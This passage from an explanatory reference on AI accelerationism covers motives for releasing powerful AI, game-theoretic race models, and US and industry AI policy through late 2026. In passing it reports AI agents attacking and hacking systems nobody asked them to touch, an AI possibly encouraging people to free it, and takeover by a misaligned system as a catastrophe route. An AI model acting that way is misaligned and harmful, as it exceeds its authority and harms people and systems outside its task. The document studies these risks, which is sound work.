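Accelerationists are far from the only people who might release a powerful AI. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, concludes that most terrorists would not cause a global catastrophe even if they had the means. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted Northern Ireland to join a united Ireland, which it could not achieve by killing everyone. Torres is more worried about people whose aims do not require anyone to survive. They include believers in a purifying apocalypse, some extreme environmentalists, killers who want as many victims as possible, and negative utilitarians, who think the only moral aim is to reduce suffering and might conclude that a world without people would be best.

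A few groups of this kind have existed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to bring about the end of the world when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* also cites RISE, a group in 1970s Chicago that sought to destroy humanity, as an example of the belief that nature would thrive without us.

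*Who shapes global risk?* summarises a test Torres later proposed for identifying such people, which is whether they would press a button that instantly killed all humans. Nearly all accelerationists would refuse. So would most successionists if they had to press it today, because it would leave no advanced AI to inherit anything. The test therefore misses them, although they might release a system that had the same effect. Torres's typology in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* would also miss someone who simply wanted to free an AI, because the four possible goals it lists are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a global war and causing extinction.

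*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional future in which small groups plot to kill everyone. Some of the plotters are successionists who want a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans and is free of their flaws. Others want to avenge past atrocities, end suffering or feel powerful. The paper does not estimate how many people would have each motive. Unlike these plotters, most successionists do not intend to kill anyone.

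Hendrycks and colleagues also mention psychopaths and sociopaths, who they say make up around 3% of the population, and workers who lose their livelihoods to automation and want revenge. Three percent is about 240 million people worldwide, nearly all of whom never try to kill anyone, so we can infer very little about AI from that figure. Malicious people want the harm itself, which makes them the most dangerous users of an open-weight model, but they seldom have the skill or access to obtain a more capable system.

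Belief in AI rights may turn out to be a serious rival to accelerationism as a motive for releasing a powerful system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to form emotional bonds with chatbots, and some to demand that the bots become autonomous. People who demand this would see releasing an AI as rescuing it, and might sincerely believe it harmless. The AI could encourage this belief, deliberately or not, by being good company. Belief in AI rights could appeal to employees and customers alike, and unlike belief in succession, it doesn't depend on a theory about the destiny of the universe. Curiosity is another possible motive, and ChaosGPT looks more like a product of curiosity or mischief than of any conviction.

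Accelerationism stands out from these motives because it has supporters near the most capable systems, and they believe they are helping. Torres distinguishes catastrophes that people cause on purpose from those they cause by mistake. Torres calculates that if 500 people each had a 1% chance per decade of accidentally pressing a button that destroyed the world, the chance of disaster in that decade would be over 99%. Most accelerationists who caused a catastrophe would do so by mistake. They would release a system because they thought it was safe or the danger was exaggerated, and would be horrified by the result.

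### The lack of a precedent

Sceptics can point out that no known attempt at mass destruction has had acceleration or succession as its motive. Aum Shinrikyo wanted an apocalypse, and RISE wanted to save nature. Moravec described machines as humanity's heirs in 1988, so anyone inclined to act on the idea has had decades to do so.

But for most of that time, until about 2023, nobody could have unleashed a general-purpose AI agent, and early ones such as ChaosGPT could do little. If the motive produced one attempt every ten years on average, there would still be about a 70% chance of seeing none between ChaosGPT and December 2026. An attempt might also go unrecognised, because a weak agent released by a successionist would look much like any other open-source project.

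Lack of capability does not fully explain why there has been no known attempt by successionists, because Aum Shinrikyo and RISE also lacked the means to destroy humanity and tried anyway. Successionists have had access to imperfect AI agents for more than three years, and as far as anyone knows they have responded only with essays, podcasts and symposia. This is some evidence that very few of them would act at the first opportunity, but much weaker evidence about what one of them would do with a system that might succeed.

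## How the ideology interacts with racing between developers

A developer can take dangerous risks without believing in acceleration. Suppose two companies are close to finishing a very powerful system, and each would like to test its system for another six months. If one waits, the other may launch first and take most of the market, so both may launch early even though both would have preferred to wait. This is racing, in which developers or states trade safety for speed because each fears that a rival will get there first. The people running both companies might even want to win because they think AI is extremely dangerous and trust themselves with it more than their rival.

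Racing and accelerationism can therefore produce the same behaviour, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which one is causing it. Formal models help because a modeller can change one developer's beliefs while keeping the competition the same.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to build AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

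Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to take full precautions, but the challenger might then overtake it by taking fewer. The most safety the leader can afford follows in four steps:

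1. If the leader chooses safety s, the challenger can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ.
2. If the challenger does this, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to it.
3. If the challenger stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the challenger.
4. The challenger therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

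Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%, even though both teams regard a disaster as the worst possible outcome. The leader would take more precautions if the challenger could not exploit them.

A longer lead or less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. If two teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5, the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive give an average risk of 67% when every team knows every team's capability. With five such teams the risk is 83%. The risk would be lower if no team knew any team's capability, including its own, at 50% with two teams and 80% with five, because no leader would see a rival close behind and cut its precautions in response.

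Developers could also reduce enmity by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If firms valued those donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of half would cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 and double the leader's safety in the example to 0.8. Real firms would presumably value the donations less, so the benefit would be smaller.

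### Adding an accelerationist to the race

In the original model, every team values a disaster at 0. In this reference's own extension, the challenger values a disaster at v, between 0 and 1, whoever causes it, while the leader still values it at 0. A successionist challenger might give a disaster some value because a disaster for humanity could still leave an AI civilisation behind.

Overtaking is now worth (s − Δ) + (1 − s + Δ)v to the challenger, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s + (1 − s)v. Staying behind is at least as good when s ≤ Δ(1 − v)/e. The challenger also can't take less than no precautions, so it can never overtake a leader whose safety is Δ or lower. Together these give:

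s = min(1, Δ × max(1, (1 − v)/e))

When v is 0 and enmity is at most 1, this is the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*. In the example, a challenger with v = 0.25 reduces the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 70%. With v = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. Raising v above 0.5 makes no difference, because nobody can overtake the leader once its safety is down to 0.2.

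A successionist challenger makes the leading team less safe, even though the leader's own beliefs have not changed. To overtake the leader, a challenger has to take even fewer precautions, and fear of disaster discourages it from doing so. A successionist challenger minds disaster less and is readier to take that risk, so the leader has to give up precautions to stay in front. If a disaster follows, the cautious leader will have caused it, without the successionist team launching anything.

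The same belief does not raise the risk when the leader holds it. If the leader valued a disaster at 0.25 and the challenger valued it at 0, the risk would stay at 60%, because the leader would still prefer success and take every precaution its lead allowed. This result is somewhat artificial because precautions in the model only slow a team down, whereas a real company that cared less about disaster might also skip tests to save money.

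Most accelerationists think disaster is unlikely and would not welcome it, and the model can represent them too. Suppose the challenger values a disaster at 0 but believes that, at any level of safety, its probability is only a fraction b of the true probability. The limit on the leader's safety becomes Δ/e − (1 − b)/b, and again it never needs to fall below Δ. If the challenger underestimates the danger by a tenth (b = 0.9), the leader's safety falls to 0.29 and the risk rises to 71%. If it underestimates the danger by a fifth, the risk is 80%. Mild overconfidence therefore raises the risk as much as a fairly extreme moral view does, and it is surely much more common. The challenger might instead be right about the danger, in which case the leader is exaggerating it and the true risk is lower.

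These calculations assume that the leader knows what the challenger believes. A leader who wrongly thought its rival was reckless would cut its own precautions as much as if the rival really were, so even an undeserved reputation for recklessness can be harmful. A joking boast, like the one Sam Altman made to Verdon, might worry a nervous competitor.

### How people behave in an experimental race

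*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played rival companies in a simple race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

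A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 30% chance.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they had expected people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices.

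Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who fell behind also tended to choose Unsafe. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But this effect barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another, and it did not appear among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The paper's title therefore emphasizes falling behind more than the results justify.

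Both patterns came from exploratory analysis, so another experiment would have to confirm them. Participants could lose only their own earnings, whereas people mainly fear that an AI race will harm others. The researchers did not measure ideology, and appetite for risk is a poor substitute, since an accelerationist may be careful with money but believe that AI is safe. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing any of their rival's choices, were more likely to choose it later, which hints at lasting differences between people. Beliefs might explain some of those differences, but so might many other things.

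If the copying is real, ideology can spread through a race in a second way. In the model, a cautious leader cuts its precautions because it calculates that it must. In the experiment, people seem to have become reckless in response to others' recklessness, even where the private risk was high.

### When firms can slow down together

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, which might let them agree to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's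 at a lower rate, β.

In the simplest version, the rate at which disasters strike, λ, is the same however far ahead of safety the leading firm is. What the firms can sustain depends on that rate:

| Rate of disaster | With g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 | What firms starting level can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
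| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

When the danger is low, each firm expects to earn more by racing than if both held back, so a promise to hold back would not last. When the danger is moderate, both firms would rather hold back, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too, since it would only lose ground by slowing down. When the danger is high enough, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

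In this model, greater danger makes restraint easier, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The results differ because a firm in the first model can survive second place and catch up later, whereas the second paper considers rivals who see coming second as an unlimited loss, which no catastrophe is large enough to outweigh.

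Beliefs matter in the first model because each firm acts on the danger it perceives. Suppose the true rate in the example is 0.8, so that pacing is possible, but one firm thinks it is 0.4. That firm would expect to do better by racing forever than by pacing forever, whatever its rival did, and its scepticism alone would make the agreement collapse. In the middle range, even a reputation for scepticism might end the agreement, since each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

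Accelerationists can fairly reply that the model supports them if the danger is low. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point with a model in which developers copy the most successful strategies. Suppose cutting corners makes development s times as fast but carries a probability p of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers are then better off on average if they all cut corners than if they all develop safely, provided p is below 1 − 1/s. For development that is 1.5 times as fast, this limit is 33%, and regulation would do more harm than good below it. Between 33% and 78%, everybody would be better off with safe development, but competition drives them to cut corners, so regulation helps. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation.

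These thresholds suit a race to build, say, a better translation program, but they are far too high for a technology that might kill everyone, because they are based only on the developers' own losses. Fudenberg and Koh also count only lost profits, and point out that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about the harm to society.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company may use a new model internally for months before the public sees it, and in that time it can build a lead that its rival can't respond to. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can last only if this delay is short, at least when the danger never becomes too great. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. Information is useful here because it lets firms catch each other breaking an agreement. The finding that ignorance makes a race safer concerns a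 different situation, in which a leader learns only how close its rival is.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan, whose model of the takeoff period was described in the argument about delay, estimates how much faster laboratories go when they compete than they would under a common rule. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories each use half their computing power to make AI more capable, and they get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set that share for all three at the level that maximised their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

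Two forces make the difference. Laboratories compete for a commercial prize that each is more likely to win by arriving early, and each of the three bears only a third of the danger its own research creates. Removing only the contest would cut the chance of catastrophe to 12%, and removing only the second force would cut it to 33%, so both are needed to produce racing this intense. These figures need some caution because Gan set the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce the 50% research share, which builds in much of the contest's importance. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the contest would explain less than half of the gap on average.

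The model does not include accelerationists, but its laboratories are impatient for profits, discounting later ones by 0.25% a month. By this reference's own rough comparison, racing in this scenario makes them choose the speed that extremely impatient laboratories would choose under a common rule. Those laboratories would have to discount the future by about 8.3% a month, 33 times as much, which would make a benefit a year away worth little more than a third of the same benefit today.

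It also limits what a single conscientious company can achieve. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. Safety audits without a limit on speed, such as those in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, would not remove the reason to race.

Some accelerationists favour openness, but in Gan's model complete openness would delay AI as well as end the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan accepts that companies fall short of this ideal because they publish late and keep some research private. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control, not the danger of people misusing what the laboratories publish.

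### The argument that a rival will do it anyway

Many people who would never call themselves accelerationists support rapid development because they fear China. Andreessen makes the same argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he calls Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument before they attack it. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. The argument has four premises:

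1. Somebody could build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's safety and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing to build AGI, or probably will.

If all four are true, a country should avoid slowing its own developers and should try to slow its rival's. Slowing a rival conflicts with accelerationists' opposition to limits on spreading AI, because a government that feared China would want to limit exports of advanced chips and might object to American companies publishing their best models. The argument from rivals therefore supports speed much better than it supports openness, and using it to oppose every restriction is inconsistent.

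The argument treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs, in which only the order matters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 each | We get 0, rival gets 4 |
| **We race** | We get 4, rival gets 0 | 2 each |

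Racing is better for us in both columns, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could also make AI safer, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In his view, the United States could use part of its lead for safety work at the critical moment, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support. In its model, with enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs a 60% risk of disaster, but one that is 0.5 ahead can take full precautions. Safety researchers may also learn most from the newest systems, so a country that fell behind might have less to study.

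However, the lead in that model is a difference in skill and resources that exists before anyone decides how careful to be. A team that gets ahead by skipping precautions can't use its lead for safety, because it would lose the lead as soon as it restored them. Aschenbrenner's plan works if a country can build its lead by other means, such as better chips or more talented researchers, and if its leaders then choose to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would make that choice. They also note that he assumes China would neither attack before the United States reached superintelligence nor resist American terms afterwards.

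### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of the premises at first and argue that racing would still be a mistake. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: a misaligned system takes over; somebody uses an obedient system to seize power; a country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI; a series of disruptions wears society down until it collapses; or people gradually hand over control because competition rewards it. Solving technical alignment directly prevents only the first. The others call for laws, treaties and institutions, and nobody knows how to speed up the political deliberation these require.

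Racing also undermines technical safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Many of them work on tests that reveal when a model has become dangerous, but a test is of little use if the developer is too afraid of falling behind to stop when a model fails. For these reasons, the two philosophers lower the payoff for both countries racing from 2 to 1.

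They then question how much the winner would gain. A country with slightly better AI than its rival might not be able to dominate it, and a large lead would be hard to keep. Spies could steal a model's weights, and AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which would stop even the most determined government. A country that feared defeat could sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might produce a big enough lead, but would also raise the chance that nobody stayed in control. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint.

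Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly true, but racing still has a slight advantage under their revised payoffs. Racing and restraint both give 3 if the rival holds back, while racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0 if the rival races. A country that could not influence its rival would therefore lose nothing by racing and might gain.

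Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Racing leads the rival to believe it is in danger, while restraint leaves room for agreements and threats that might keep it from racing. On the revised payoffs, restraint is better if it reduces the probability that the rival races by more than a third. For example, if an American race would make China 90% likely to race, American restraint would be worthwhile if it brought that likelihood below 60%. This condition is demanding but not absurd. It would be easier to meet if cooperation brought benefits of its own, as they expect, or if a race between two powers were worse than being dominated by one of them.

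Much then depends on whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who concluded that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government intent on winning such a race would hardly do.

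This evidence supports the claim that no all-out race had begun better than the claim that none will. Public statements can't rule out a secret programme, and Chinese companies' models were close behind the best American ones by July 2026. A country can also compete hard to sell AI without trying to reach superintelligence first. If China is only doing that, the fourth premise rests on a prediction that China will join a race to superintelligence, and an American race could help make that prediction come true.

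Rendall and colleagues add that a race could start a war even if neither side wanted one. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so two governments might disagree about who was stronger and both expect to win. If either feared that the other's AI would soon find its submarines or stop its missiles, it might be quicker to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Some experts think countermeasures would defeat such attempts, but the fear could be dangerous even if they are right.

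The alternatives have problems too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this could gain time, but that sabotage could escalate into war and that better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without large, visible data centres. They prefer international agreements with inspections and penalties, but admit there are few concrete proposals for penalties that are strong enough. Joint safety research is a more modest step that might succeed even if the rest fails. It would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

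### Where belief makes the most difference

The extended version of *Racing to the Precipice* shows that an accelerationist belief can add to the risk from competition, but adds little when competition alone already makes the risk high. The table gives the risk of disaster when the leader is 0.2 ahead, for different levels of enmity between the teams and different values the challenger places on a disaster.

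| Enmity | Disaster worth 0 | Disaster worth 0.25 | Disaster worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The belief has no effect when there is no enmity, because a challenger who doesn't mind who wins has no reason to replace a safer leader, or when enmity is at its highest, because the leader has already given up every precaution that the challenger could exploit. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed this highest level of enmity, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that the same attitude could return in a race for AI. At either extreme, persuading every accelerationist to change their mind would not make anyone safer.

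The belief adds the most risk in the second row, where the rivalry is mild. Two teams that distrust each other a little could otherwise build AI safely, but if one is indifferent to disaster, the risk of disaster is 25% or 50%. Companies trying to agree on a slower pace are in roughly this position, so a single accelerationist among them could matter much more than one in an all-out race between hostile states.

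The first row understates the effect ideology can have without competition. The model includes no penalty for waiting, but someone who believes that every day of delay kills thousands of people has a reason to hurry even without a rival. A monopoly run by such a person might launch too early, although, unlike a racing company, it could also pause without losing its position.

Accelerationist ideas can also make a race more likely by changing what people expect of their rivals. Anyone who agrees with Barnett and colleagues, or with Sutton, that humanity can't hold AI back in the long run will conclude that their rival will race whatever they do. Given the payoffs above, that belief makes racing the better choice. If both sides hold it, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that restraint was never possible.

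Competition in turn gives companies a reason to use accelerationist arguments. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. A company would have good commercial reasons to say this even if its leaders thought the race was a disaster.

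## Influence on government and company policy

Accelerationist ideas could also contribute to a catastrophe without anybody releasing a system on purpose. Officials who believe that safety rules do more harm than good may repeal them, and a company may then miss or hide a danger that the rules would have exposed. Verdon claims that e/acc kept the United States from over-regulating AI. Whether he is right depends on which safeguards the country gave up and why its leaders wanted to.

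### Federal policy since January 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". The government lost a legal right to see test results, though Biden's order had never given it the power to block a dangerous model.

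Some of Trump's advisers came from the circles where e/acc had become popular. David Sacks, who led his AI policy, was a venture capitalist, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

The administration published its full strategy, "America's AI Action Plan", that July. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported its central claim, that winning the AI race is both a national security and an economic imperative. The plan encouraged open-weight models and called for removing "onerous regulations", in the words of a later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It also included measures that a strict accelerationist would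 have liked much less: government testing of frontier models for national security risks, tighter enforcement of limits on chip exports, and funding for research on understanding and controlling AI.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that relied on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. Three months later the government had not published the framework, and a coalition of advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Officials had regained some of the access that Biden's order had given them by law, but only to companies that agreed, and the public could not check the terms.

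### State laws and campaign money

With no general federal law on AI safety, states wrote their own. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The best argument against such laws is that each state could impose different rules, which would burden start-ups most.

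In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Dario Amodei, who had campaigned against the ban, later complained that its supporters wanted to stop the states without passing any federal rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the complaint and calls it absurd to block state laws without federal rules to replace them. He would let Congress override state laws on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier models.

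After a second attempt in Congress stalled, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The White House said the order's purpose was to protect innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order mattered mainly as a threat. In 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating any new regulator, according to the summary for *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Congress had not enacted the proposal by July.

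Companies also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules, began in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its donors included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These donations are clearer evidence of what donors want than of their influence on policy. The November 2026 elections did not settle the dispute over regulation in the industry's favour. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) said at the end of that month that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were building.

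### From "hoax" to accord

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later, he met the heads of the AI industry to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control and audit:

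1. **Internal controls** that monitor what a model can do and how well it follows its developers' intentions, including whether it hacks other systems or could help with biological or chemical attacks.
2. **An internal team** that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
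4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These are sensible measures, and the fourth lets bad news bypass a chief executive who would prefer not to hear it. The need was clear that same day. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that while Sam Altman was presenting OpenAI's new products, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

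The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves, while Vance praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. But Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

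By November Trump had stopped dismissing the danger of AI, but his opposition to binding rules had hardly changed. In early October he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence. The same week, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described him as unwilling to cooperate with Beijing, but in November he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Reuters quoted him that month as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

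### Companies that slow themselves down

The main challenge to this approach came from inside the industry. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

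Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have. Second, democratic governments and their companies would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The same objection applies to the auditors in the White House accord.

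On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. But he asked for a law covering risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

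Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

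*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives median estimates of how much time the training delay and waiting periods would gain. During a waiting period, a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
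| A 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for waiting periods are all very uncertain, and they assume that companies observe the waiting periods throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Six weeks shrink to a few days largely because Anthropic continues its research while the training run is on hold. A waiting period, by contrast, keeps each new model out of the research that would produce the next one.

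A delay of two or three days would do little to hold back dangerous AI, but Amodei's stated aim was security and alignment. Six more weeks spent protecting a model's weights could prevent a theft, a benefit the forecast does not measure. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may matter more than the delay.

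Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how hard the safety problem is, and the White House's objection to rules would be a mistake if either side is right.

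Commercial motives could also explain some of this caution. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading laboratories may sincerely want a slower pace, but that it would also help them strategically by giving them time to deal with problems created by rapid model progress. Karpf pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when it announced the training delay. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors apparently did not see the delay as a disaster for the business.

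### Why an accelerationist might want pacing

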